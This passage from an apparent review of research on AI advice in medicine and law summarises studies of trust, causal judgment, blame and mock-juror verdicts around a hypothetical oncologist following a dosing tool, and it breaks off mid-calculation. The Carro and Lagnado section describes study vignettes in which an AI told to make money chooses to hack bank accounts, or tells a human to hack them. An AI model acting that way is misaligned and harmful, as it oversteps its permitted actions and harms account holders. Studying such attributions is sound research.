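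The symptom and each clinician were right two thirds of the time, so each one doubled the odds of the disease it pointed to. If the symptom and two clinicians all pointed to appendicitis, the odds were 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and participants should have been 89% confident. If another clinician disagreed, the odds halved to 4 to 1, and participants should have been 80% confident.

The researchers compared participants' confidence with these figures and estimated a weight for each source. A weight of 1 means people used the evidence exactly as much as its accuracy justified. The symptom had a weight of 1.41, human clinicians 1.00 and AI clinicians 0.87. For someone with no other evidence, these weights imply a confidence of about 73% after seeing the symptom, 67% after a human's diagnosis and 65% after an AI's.

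When people become more confident as the evidence gets stronger, Zhong and colleagues count this as informational influence. They detected no difference in this influence between human and AI advisers, although their test could rule out only a large one. They also found that people gave more weight to human advice than to AI advice, which they interpret as normative influence because the humans were no more accurate than the AIs.

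That interpretation is doubtful. The clinicians were fictitious and nobody was watching, so participants had no one to fit in with. The humans' accuracy also justified a weight of 1.00, so participants gave the humans the right weight and the AIs too little. They may have doubted that the AIs were right two thirds of the time, or that several AIs had independent information. Zhong and colleagues accept that people might see a group of AIs as a single adviser.

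In the second experiment, 50 people saw three advisers of one type and one of the other, such as three AIs and one human. The accuracy of each type varied and appeared on the screen. This is how often participants chose the majority's diagnosis:

| Majority | More accurate than the lone adviser | Less accurate than the lone adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 75% | 32% |
| Three AIs | 75% | 31% |

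Whether advice came from humans or AIs no longer mattered, and both kinds of advice had a weight of 0.30, but accuracy mattered a great deal. People rejected a less accurate majority about 68% of the time, and because there were only two diagnoses, this meant choosing the other one. If the lone adviser always backed that other diagnosis, people sided with the more accurate advice 68% of the time when one adviser gave it and 75% of the time when three did, so tripling the number of advisers would have added only seven percentage points.

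Participants may still have combined accuracy and the number of advisers poorly. If three advisers who are each right 65% of the time agree on a diagnosis and one who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the majority's diagnosis is correct about 73% of the time, given no other evidence. Someone who always sides with the most accurate adviser would choose the less likely diagnosis in such cases. Participants chose the more likely diagnosis 68% of the time both when the evidence for it was weakest and when it was strongest, so they seem to have used the displayed accuracy as a rough guide.

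The second experiment best fits the account in which frequency works only by changing beliefs about quality. The formula behind it multiplies the number of advisers by a measure of their accuracy, which is zero for advisers who are right half the time, so a hundred such advisers would count for no more than one. Likewise, Ella's family would have reason to care how many oncologists follow Oncology-AI only if they thought oncologists could tell a good tool from a bad one. But the participants were choosing a diagnosis and were paid for getting it right, which is a different task from judging whether somebody else behaved normally. In the stagnar experiments, commonness influenced judgments of normality even when people already knew which length was best.

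### When common use is good evidence

People can reasonably treat common use as evidence of quality when users decide independently. Suppose 100 oncologists try Oncology-AI, and each forms an impression of whether it is better than their own judgment. These impressions are right two thirds of the time. If the tool is poor and each oncologist acts only on their own impression, the chance that at least half adopt it is less than one in 1,000. Widespread use would therefore be strong evidence that the tool is good.

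Now suppose the oncologists decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones decided but not why. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own impression. The first two have good impressions and adopt the tool. The third has a bad impression, but two good impressions outweigh it, so she adopts the tool too. She would have adopted it whatever her own impression, so the fourth oncologist learns nothing from her decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later oncologist up to the hundredth. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this process in 1992 and called it an informational cascade.

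A poor tool can easily become common in this way. The chance that the first two oncologists are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, and the chance that both are right is four in nine. Otherwise their decisions cancel out and the next two start afresh. A poor tool therefore becomes common one time in five. Everyone in this example reasons sensibly, but use by 100 oncologists is no better evidence of the tool's quality than the opinions of two.

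Real oncologists talk to one another and see how their patients do, so they can correct an early mistake. But if a hospital buys Oncology-AI and builds it into its prescribing software, 200 doctors may use it because of one decision by a purchasing committee. The behavioural-science consultancy BIT (2025) gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example of how early adoption can entrench an inferior standard. Common use is better evidence when doctors chose the tool freely, compared its results with their own and could have stopped using it. Even then, it is evidence about the tool in general, not about patients like Ella.

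Copying also makes it harder to compare an AI's advice with common practice. The prescribing study's chart showed doses from 2001 to 2012, so the AI could not have influenced them. Once most doctors follow an AI, a chart of their usual doses will largely show its recommendations. A juror who hears that the AI recommended 4,500 mg, and that most oncologists now give 4,500 mg in such cases, may think that two sources agree when there is only one.

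Jurors may give common practice a lot of weight. A study by Jaeger, described in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), found that people judged failing to take a precaution much more negligent if 90% of others took it than if 10% did. Researchers can also test whether information about common use helps or misleads people who use AI. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compares several kinds of messages about norms by whether people follow a chatbot's correct advice and resist its incorrect advice. In a similar study of Oncology-AI, researchers could tell some oncologists that most of their colleagues follow the tool. If this increased how often they followed its wrong recommendations as much as its right ones, the message would have made them more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad.

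## Trust in and blame for people who follow AI advice

Suppose a dosage that Oncology-AI recommended harms Ella, and her family learns that Dr. Jones followed the recommendation. They may trust him less with her next treatment. They may also think that his decision caused the harm, blame him for it, or want him punished. People often confuse these reactions, but each can occur without the others. The nurse who set up the infusion helped cause the harm, yet few people would blame her for giving the dose on the chart. A relative might blame Dr. Jones for this mistake and still trust him with future patients, believing that he will never make it again.

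Researchers have studied all four reactions to people who use AI, but they have rarely asked how common or appropriate participants thought that use was.

### Trust in doctors who consult AI

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which members of the German public were asked to imagine being an eye doctor's patient. Each participant read four stories, one about an emergency visit for a detached retina. In one version, the doctor examined the images of the eye without help. In another, an AI system highlighted features of the images. In the third, it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final diagnosis, and participants never learned whether the AI agreed with it.

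In the first experiment, 489 participants rated their trust in medical decisions from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. So people trusted the decision less when the AI did the part of the job they regarded as the doctor's, but they did not object to AI as such.

The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output together with the images or only after giving their own assessment.

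| What the AI did | When the doctor saw it | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features | With the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features | After an own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | With the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | After an own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

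When the doctor saw everything at once, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor made an assessment first, the difference was 0.19 points, which may be due to chance.

Willingness to follow the advice changed less. The first experiment found no detectable differences between groups, and in the second, no group was detectably less willing than the patients whose doctor used no AI. Every story ended with a worrying finding that needed treatment, so people may have preferred the safer choice even if they disliked how the doctor had reached the decision. Similarly, Ella might accept a dosage from a doctor she only partly trusts because refusing chemotherapy frightens her more.

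Neither experiment measured how common or how proper participants thought such use of AI was. In their written comments, many participants gave opinions on whether it was proper. One wrote that a doctor "should always make a diagnosis on their own". Others worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and wanted the AI to serve as a second opinion.

These comments suggest two reasons why the order might matter. A patient may believe that two independent assessments catch more errors than one, which is a belief about quality. Or she may hold the prescriptive norm that a doctor owes every patient his own judgment, much as Susienka argues. A doctor who makes an assessment first would satisfy a patient with either belief. To separate the two beliefs, researchers could tell participants that both orders are equally accurate and test whether they still prefer the doctor to go first.

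The participants were about 25 years old on average, and most combined a job with part-time study, unlike typical patients with glaucoma. The researchers also excluded 108 of the 850 people who answered the second survey because they misremembered the order, although including them did not change the pattern. A more basic limit for Dr. Jones's case is that readers could not tell whether any of the doctors in the stories followed the advice of the AI they consulted.

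### When the doctor and the AI disagree

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,606 American adults imagined receiving the results of a lung cancer screening scan. Depending on the version, they heard from a radiologist alone or from a radiologist and an AI. When they heard from both, the experiment made clear how the two opinions compared. The recommendation was either another scan in six months, for a low risk of cancer, or further imaging at once, for a medium risk.

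| Version | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the test the radiologist recommended | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63% | 7.45 |
| AI and radiologist agree | 4.55 | 63% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist recommends more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist recommends less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 48% | 6.82 |

Of the two radiologists who disagreed with the AI, people gave lower ratings only to the one who wanted less testing. A preference for caution explains this better than a belief that doctors ought to follow AI, which would have lowered both radiologists' ratings. Anyone who has just heard that the risk of cancer is 5% to 15% may want another test, whoever gave the figure.

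Participants' general attitudes to medical care support this reading. The 40% who said they usually want everything possible done agreed especially strongly with the radiologist who recommended more testing, and especially weakly with the one who recommended less. Another 19% said they prefer to do only what is necessary.

The experiment did not include a condition in which a second human radiologist disagreed, so it cannot show whether the AI's opinion counted for more or less than a colleague's would have. Controlling for participants' self-reported attitudes to medical AI did not change the results, but the reported measures do not include how often participants thought radiologists follow such systems. The finding is also hard to apply to Ella. The higher dose treats her cancer more aggressively but is more likely to poison her, so it is not obvious which dosage is the cautious one.

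### Rulings and statutes written with AI

Courts depend on a different kind of trust, since people have to accept rulings they dislike. Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, ran a survey and two experiments on whether using AI weakens what he calls the law's "halo". He means that people treat the law as a moral authority, that it influences their own moral beliefs, and that they take it as a sign of what others believe.

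*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes an experiment on courts in which participants read about a dispute over the permitted use of a public park. Depending on the version, the court worked alone, used AI for legal research, or only approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted. The text of the ruling was identical in every version. The halo was strongest when the court worked alone, weaker when AI did the research, and weakest when AI also wrote the opinion. An experiment on legislation found the same order for statutes.

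Readers may see identically worded rulings as differing in quality. Few readers can check whether a judge weighed the right precedents, so they may infer the care behind a ruling from who wrote it. The version with the most AI also describes a court that merely approved somebody else's work, which readers could object to even if a law clerk had done the drafting.

The perceived norm in the halo concerns the conduct a law governs. A person can take the ruling as a sign of what most people accept in parks without knowing how many judges use AI. None of the halo's three parts covers how common or proper the judge's use of AI seems.

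Beliefs about how often judges use AI could easily affect how people react when a judge does. In 2023, the English appeal judge Colin Birss said publicly that he had put a summary by ChatGPT into a judgment. Somebody who thinks most judges now do this might care less than somebody who has never heard of it. Avery considers the objection that courts have already adopted AI without a measurable fall in public trust, and that political polarisation better explains the declines in trust. This objection is compatible with the experiments, because the participants knew exactly what the AI had done, while most people who read about a real ruling do not.

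### Why unusual actions seem like causes

Unlike the studies of trust, a theory about how people judge causes gives a direct reason to expect Dr. Jones's reputation to depend on what other oncologists do. A 2008 experiment by Knobe and the philosopher Ben Fraser used a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but in practice both do. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People agreed more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

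*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) explains judgments like this by how people imagine alternatives. An earlier paper, *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016), applies the idea both to rare events and to things people ought not to do. Neither paper is about AI, but the theory is easy to apply to Ella's case if we suppose that the harm required both a bad recommendation from the tool and a doctor who followed it.

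1. An onlooker imagines different versions of that day. The more normal something is, the more often it appears in them. Let *p* be the share of versions in which Dr. Jones follows the tool, and *q* the share in which the tool makes a recommendation this bad.
2. In a share 1 − *p* of the versions, Dr. Jones does not follow the tool. The onlooker leaves the bad recommendation as it was and sees that Ella would have been unharmed. All of these versions suggest that his decision made the difference.
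3. In the remaining share *p*, he follows the tool, and the onlooker asks whether that is enough to harm Ella. It is enough only if the tool also makes a bad recommendation, which happens in a share *q* of these versions.
4. The strength of his decision as a cause is the sum:

strength = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*

The same steps for the tool's recommendation give (1 − *q*) + *q* × *p*. The table uses invented values, with *p* at 0.2 when following the tool is rare and 0.8 when it is usual. The strengths run from 0 to 1 and are meant for comparing cases, not for predicting anyone's exact rating.

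| The tool's bad recommendations | Cause | Following is rare | Following is usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual (*q* = 0.2) | Dr. Jones's decision | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Unusual (*q* = 0.2) | The recommendation | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| As normal as good ones (*q* = 0.5) | Dr. Jones's decision | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| As normal as good ones (*q* = 0.5) | The recommendation | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When few doctors follow the tool, it is easy to imagine Dr. Jones ignoring it too, so his decision to follow it stands out as a cause. When nearly all of them follow it, the bad recommendation stands out instead. By the same logic, if a doctor ignored a tool that everyone else follows and his patient came to harm, he would look more like the cause.

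The theory also predicts that the effect of common use depends on the quality of the tool's advice. Common use lowers the strength of Dr. Jones's decision by 0.48 when the tool seldom makes bad errors, but by only 0.30 when it often does, because a doctor who follows an unreliable tool is likely to harm somebody even on an ordinary day. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a study with 1,008 participants, supports this part of the theory for human agents. It also confirms two further predictions, which together mean that the effect of one agent's norm violation depends on whether the other agent has violated a norm too.

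People's views about what doctors should do affect the calculation through *p*. In the earlier invented example, a sceptic and an enthusiast about AI advice had the same belief about how often doctors follow it, but the sceptic considered a rate of 48% normal and the enthusiast 68%. Using these rates for *p*, with *q* at 0.2, gives Dr. Jones's decision a strength of 0.62 for the sceptic and 0.46 for the enthusiast. This requires the extra assumption that a normal rate equals the share of imagined versions, which nobody has tested for AI.

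The prediction reverses if either event alone would have been enough. Suppose Dr. Jones had settled on 4,500 mg before he opened the program, and the pharmacy would have prepared that dose on a request from either him or the tool. Ella would have been harmed even if he had decided otherwise, so step 2 contributes nothing and the strength is *p*. His decision now seems less of a cause when it is unusual. Icard and colleagues call this "abnormal deflation", and people's judgments showed it in two studies. On this theory, common use therefore protects a doctor only if onlookers believe that the harm required both the advice and the decision to follow it.

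A rival explanation is that people first disapprove of an action and then exaggerate its causal role to justify blaming someone. If so, rarity alone should not matter when nobody objects to the action. Researchers have found similar patterns when a machine part malfunctions. People do not morally condemn machine parts, so this favours the account based on imagined alternatives. Even if that account is right, it covers only judgments about causes, and someone who thinks Dr. Jones caused the harm might still excuse him.

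### Blame when humans and machines both act

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, who read about humans and machines that acted independently and contributed to harm in driving, medicine or the military. Participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and this difference did not depend on whether the agent was human or machine. In the last study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

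The last result resembles the theory's prediction that Dr. Jones's decision will seem less of a cause as the tool's error stands out more, although the result concerns blame rather than cause. It also suggests that people do not simply excuse or condemn machines. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than they blamed a person or company for the same decision.

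Meier and colleagues varied whether an agent broke a norm, which is different from whether the agent did something unusual. The professor who took a pen broke a norm, even though professors often took pens. Meier and colleagues' machines also acted on their own, whereas Oncology-AI gives advice that a doctor can refuse.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants. They told participants that a bank's loan team had made a mistake, but not which member was at fault. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee.

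| Mistake | Participant's role | Employee working with a colleague | Employee working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Employee | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified client information | Onlooker | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | Onlooker | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Employee | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination | Onlooker | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discrimination | Employee | 45.3 | 55.6 |

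Participants always assigned the employee a larger share of the responsibility for work done with an AI than for work done with a colleague, even when they were rating themselves. Because the scale divides responsibility between the two, the AI received a smaller share than a colleague would have. Still, in the first row, people who imagined working with the AI assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

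Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see the employee as freer than the AI to decide otherwise. In the study that measured this perceived autonomy, it accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference. That estimate relies on a correlation, since the researchers did not vary autonomy. They also propose that people draw on social norms about how workplaces use AI, but they did not measure those norms.

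Their explanation implies another way that common use could protect Dr. Jones from blame. If every oncologist at his hospital follows the tool, his critics may suspect that he had little choice. But a practice can be common and still voluntary, so a study could distinguish this explanation from the theory of abnormal causes by stating that doctors were free to ignore the tool.

### Cause without blame

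Carro and Lagnado had participants from Britain and the United States read about money stolen from hacked bank accounts. Participants rated cause and blame separately for each party, on scales from 0 to 100. The stories varied in who gave the instruction, who did the hacking, and whether the instruction mentioned hacking or only asked for money.

| Story | Human: cause | Human: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
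|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

In the first story, the AI scored 62 for cause but 47 for blame, even though it did the hacking. A human who carried out the same instruction scored 84 for cause and 87 for blame. People seem to accept that a machine following orders causes a result, without blaming it to the same degree.

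The third story is the closest to Dr. Jones's, because a human does what an AI has told him to do. A human who followed an AI's explicit instruction to hack bank accounts was rated only 9 points lower for cause and 7 points lower for blame than one who thought of hacking on his own. Dr. Jones's critics might reduce his blame by more, because he had some reason to think that the dosage was right, whereas everybody knows that hacking bank accounts is wrong.

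A further study added the AI's developer, who had skipped its safety tests or ignored their results. Participants then gave the human user lower ratings, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. If Ella's family learned that the maker of Oncology-AI had skipped its tests, they might blame Dr. Jones less and the tool as much as before. Carro and Lagnado explain most of their results in terms of autonomy and intention. They did not vary or measure how often people use AI in any of these ways.

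### Punishing people who took bad advice

People can hold someone responsible and still be unwilling to pay to punish them. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) report in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* that lawyers in the United States have been fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on false or misleading AI output. Their experiment tested how members of the public punish someone who acts on selfish advice.

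The researchers first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Before choosing, some of them read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. The main participants, 633 Americans, then read about each kind of choice and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who made it. Each point spent took three from that person. The points were worth real money, and the researchers carried out a random selection of the punishments.

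| Selfish choice made after | Human advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

People spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish person who had received no advice. Following selfish advice reduced this by about a fifth, and defying generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no detectable difference, and the study was large enough for this result to be informative. After selfish advice, the results are compatible with a difference of at most about a third of a point in either direction.

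Participants also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser on a scale from 0 (only the person was responsible) to 100 (only the adviser was). When the person had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. Participants therefore held people who followed AI slightly more responsible, the same direction as in the loan study, but did not punish them more.

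A two-point gap may be too small to show up in what people will pay for. Also, the responsibility question mentioned the adviser, while the punishment question concerned only the person who chose. Ella's family might think less about Oncology-AI when deciding how much Dr. Jones should pay than when dividing responsibility between the two.

People who gave to charity after a human advised them to be selfish received slightly more punishment than those who gave without any advice (2.24 points against 1.92), which is hard to explain if advice matters only as an excuse. Some participants may dislike it when a person ignores advice, whatever the advice was. If so, a doctor who overrules an AI for good reasons could be blamed more for doing so, although the difference was small and the researchers did not test this in medicine.

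### The gap between norms and blame

None of these AI studies told some participants that a use of AI was common and others that it was rare. Leib and colleagues came closest to measuring beliefs about how common AI use is, by asking participants after each punishment to rate how common, socially appropriate and justifiable the behaviour was. But these ratings were about keeping or sharing the money rather than about using AI, and participants who had just punished someone had a motive to call the behaviour unusual. The experiments on convention did vary how common AI seemed, but they measured reactions such as regret, not blame for a person who acts on advice.

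The claim that common use protects Dr. Jones from blame is therefore partly an inference. It assumes that people who learn that a practice is common find it more normal, that they see a more normal action as less of a cause, and that they blame people less when their actions are weaker causes. Bear and Knobe's experiments support the first assumption and the research on abnormal causes supports the second, but neither studied AI advice. The third does not always hold, since participants assigned the hacking AI a good deal more of the cause than of the blame.

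A study could test the whole chain by varying how many oncologists follow Oncology-AI and asking about both the doctor and the tool. If common use only makes people more lenient towards doctors, ratings of Dr. Jones as a cause should fall while ratings of the tool's recommendation stay the same. According to the theory of abnormal causes, the tool's ratings should rise. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting this rise if they described a tool that often makes mistakes. In the invented example, the strength of the recommendation as a cause rises from 0.60 to 0.90 if bad recommendations are as normal as good ones, but only from 0.84 to 0.96 if bad ones are unusual, because it starts near the top of the scale.

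## Mock-juror studies of doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Ella's relatives can blame Dr. Jones for any reason, but if she sues, the jury must decide whether he met the **standard of care**, the legal measure of what a reasonable professional would have done. Researchers have asked members of the public to judge this as mock jurors, using stories about doctors who followed or rejected AI advice.

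### How far custom settles what is reasonable

In most negligence cases, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the case. In 1903, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that usual practice may show what people ought to do, but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. Judge Learned Hand applied the rule in 1932 to the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost its barge in a storm after sailing without a working radio. Hand held the owner liable even though tug owners did not generally supply radios, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

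Courts have traditionally given custom more weight in medical malpractice. Doctors had to show the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and those who followed customary practice had usually met this standard. Lay jurors cannot work out a chemotherapy dosage, so each side calls expert witnesses to tell them what oncologists do. The law also protects a doctor who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession, even if the practice is not the most common one.

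This deference has weakened. Some American states now judge doctors by what a reasonable physician would do, so a customary practice can be found careless. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, also approved a restatement of malpractice law that measures care by what similar providers regard as competent, not simply by what they usually do. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often adopt them.

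Under the customary test, Dr. Jones could easily defend prescribing 900 mg but would struggle to defend 4,500 mg, whatever Oncology-AI recommended. Price, Gerke and Cohen therefore concluded in 2019 that doctors were safest using AI to confirm decisions that already fell within standard care. Under the newer test, a jury is freer to consider whether the tool was good enough to justify an unusual dosage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the present as a transition in which using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor may face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

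### What mock jurors do with information about custom

Judges usually give jurors little guidance beyond phrases such as "ordinary care" and "a reasonably careful person". Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, ran four experiments on how people apply these phrases. They are the most direct evidence on how jurors might respond to a statement about what most people do, though none concerned AI advice.

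In the first experiment, 99 Americans each judged four lawsuits against companies that had skipped a safety measure. In one, a man suffered burns in a collision with a chemical truck, and reinforced sides on the truck would have prevented the burns. Participants read that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought reinforced trucks, and that these trucks would save society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than ordinary ones. Many legal scholars endorse the Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

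Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point scale on which higher numbers mean greater negligence. A follow-up with 111 people used a much larger gap between costs and benefits, in case the original figures had been too similar for participants to notice the difference.

| | 10% would have taken the precaution | 90% would have taken it |
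|---|---|---|
| Negligence rating, original experiment | 10.27 | 15.25 |
| Found the company negligent, original experiment | 49% | 77% |
| Negligence rating, larger cost gap | 12.10 | 15.13 |
| Found the company negligent, larger cost gap | 59% | 77% |

In the original experiment, skipping a common precaution rather than a rare one raised the rating by 4.98 points. Skipping a precaution that was worth its cost, rather than one that was not, raised it by only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. With the larger cost gap, cost had practically no effect.

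Each participant judged both kinds of case, so some may have noticed the changing percentage and guessed what the experiment was about. Jaeger therefore analyzed only the first case each participant judged. Among those who read that 90% would have taken the precaution, 74% found the company negligent, compared with 41% of those who read that 10% would have, so the effect does not depend on comparing cases.

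These experiments come close to varying frequency and quality together, because whether a precaution is worth its cost is one measure of whether it is good practice. They showed no reliable interaction between the two. They also provide evidence on whether individual jurors combine standards or use just one. Nineteen of the 99 participants condemned the company in both cases where the precaution was common and in neither of the others, about three times as many as expected by chance. Five condemned it in both cases where the precaution was worth its cost and in neither of the others. The remaining 75 fitted neither pattern, so most participants were weighing something else as well.

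Custom gave the companies only partial protection, so mock jurors seem to share Hand's view that a practice can be careless even if everyone follows it. When nine in ten others would also have skipped the precaution, about half of the participants still found the company negligent, and 42% did so even when the precaution was also not worth its cost. A further experiment with 60 people varied the share of others who would have taken the precaution from 0% to 90%. Ratings averaged 10.85, about the middle of the scale, at 0%, and rose to 12.03 at 25% and 15.77 at 90%, with no clear jump once most others would have taken it.

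The finding about cost needs correcting, because Jaeger (2025) later reported in *The Hand Formula’s Unequal Inputs* that whether a precaution is worth its cost has some influence on lay judgments, and that the probability of harm matters most. The earlier experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

### The same lawsuits put to language models

*The Generative Reasonable Person* repeats the first of these experiments with seven language models in place of people. Each model judged the four lawsuits while playing 99 invented people with specified ages, jobs and politics, and then again without a role. The model judged each lawsuit in a fresh session, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

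| Change in negligence rating | People | Models playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution common rather than rare | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution worth its cost | +1.1 (may be chance) | +4.41 |

All but one of the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as people did. Legal textbooks teach the reverse order, and the models' training data includes many of them. The effect of common practice was about twice as large in the models as in people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Assigning the models a role brought the effect of cost closer to the human figure but pushed the effect of common practice further from it. A lawyer who asked a model how jurors would react to evidence of custom might learn the direction of their reaction but would get a poor estimate of its size.

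### Four versions of Ella's case

In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, Dr. Jones gives the other dosage whenever he rejects the tool's recommendation, and Ella is harmed in all four versions. A higher rating on the seven-point scale means that participants judged the decision more reasonable, which implies a lower risk of liability.

The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 Americans in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Nearly all of the others had failed comprehension questions about the story. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They told participants that Ella had sued, that the treatment had undoubtedly caused her decline, and that only the reasonableness of the decision remained in dispute. The table groups the average ratings by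 the dosage Ella received.

| Participants | 900 mg, as the tool advised | 900 mg, against its advice | 4,500 mg, as the tool advised | 4,500 mg, against its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, repeat study | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Giving the standard dosage and following the tool each made the decision seem more reasonable to the Americans. In 2020, following the tool raised the rating by 1.22 points whether Dr. Jones gave 900 mg or 4,500 mg. Giving the standard dosage raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the tool had recommended it, so the two effects add. Tobia and colleagues report an interaction between what the tool recommended and whether the doctor accepted it. Those two facts together determine which dosage Ella received, so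 their interaction measures the effect of the standard dosage.

Rejecting unorthodox advice does not protect a doctor. In 2020, accepting it received a slightly better rating than rejecting it (5.09 against 4.55), which contradicts the customary test. Dr. Jones received the worst rating when the tool recommended the standard dosage and he gave 4,500 mg anyway.

Following the tool was an advantage in both American studies, but the advantage fell by two thirds in the repeat study, from 1.22 points to 0.42. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the meantime, or the slightly different wording may have mattered. Among German adults, following the tool was worth 0.30 points with the standard dosage and only 0.07 with the unorthodox one, so they seem to have cared more about standard care. German doctors rated every version more leniently than German laypeople did, and rated accepting the unorthodox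 dosage as highly as accepting the standard one. The doctors' views matter because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, not a lay jury. But these doctors came from four university hospitals and may have lacked the forensic experience of court experts.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting and rejecting unorthodox advice are "statistically equivalent". Their test counts two averages as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points among the Americans. In the same group, accepting and rejecting standard advice differed by 0.71 points, which the researchers treat as legally important. The test therefore rules out a large advantage for either choice, but there could still be one large enough to matter to a defendant.

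### One kind of juror or two

The additive pattern does not show that each juror weighs both factors. Suppose that 64% of jurors care only whether Dr. Jones followed the tool, and 36% care only whether the dosage was standard. Jurors who see what they want give an average of 5.77, and the others give 3.87. The predicted ratings for unorthodox advice are then:

- accepted: 0.64 × 5.77 + 0.36 × 3.87 = 5.09
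- rejected: 0.36 × 5.77 + 0.64 × 3.87 = 4.55

These match the 2020 results to two decimal places. Tobia and colleagues reject this explanation because the ratings in each group formed a single peak, whereas two kinds of juror should have produced two. But the two kinds would differ by only 1.9 points on average, and individual ratings varied so much (standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.9) that the peaks would probably merge. Better evidence against the explanation is that 77% of participants, when asked how much each factor had mattered to them, rated both at or above the midpoint of the scale. However, participants may have been reluctant to call a factor unimportant just after reading a question about it.

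The comprehension checks left 401 people in the version where Dr. Jones accepted standard advice but only 284 in the version where he rejected unorthodox advice. If the groups started out about equal, the checks removed roughly a fifth of the first group and nearly half of the second, so the people who remained may have differed in more than the story they read. Tobia and colleagues found that the results held when they included the people the checks had removed.

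Because Ella is always harmed, the doctor's choice also affects whether the tool seems to have been right. If Dr. Jones followed the advice, it turned out badly, and if he rejected it, jurors can assume that the tool's dosage would have been better. The experiment therefore cannot show whether jurors dislike doctors overruling AI in general or only when the doctor turns out to be wrong. Real lawsuits have the same feature, since patients seldom sue over a good outcome.

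For the same reason, the ratings cover only half of a doctor's legal risk, which depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors react to it. Suppose a jury would find against Dr. Jones in 40% of harmful cases if he had followed the tool and in 60% if he had overruled it. These figures are invented, as are the chances of harm. If he thinks that following the tool would harm 20% of patients like Ella and overruling it would harm 10%, his chances of losing a lawsuit are:

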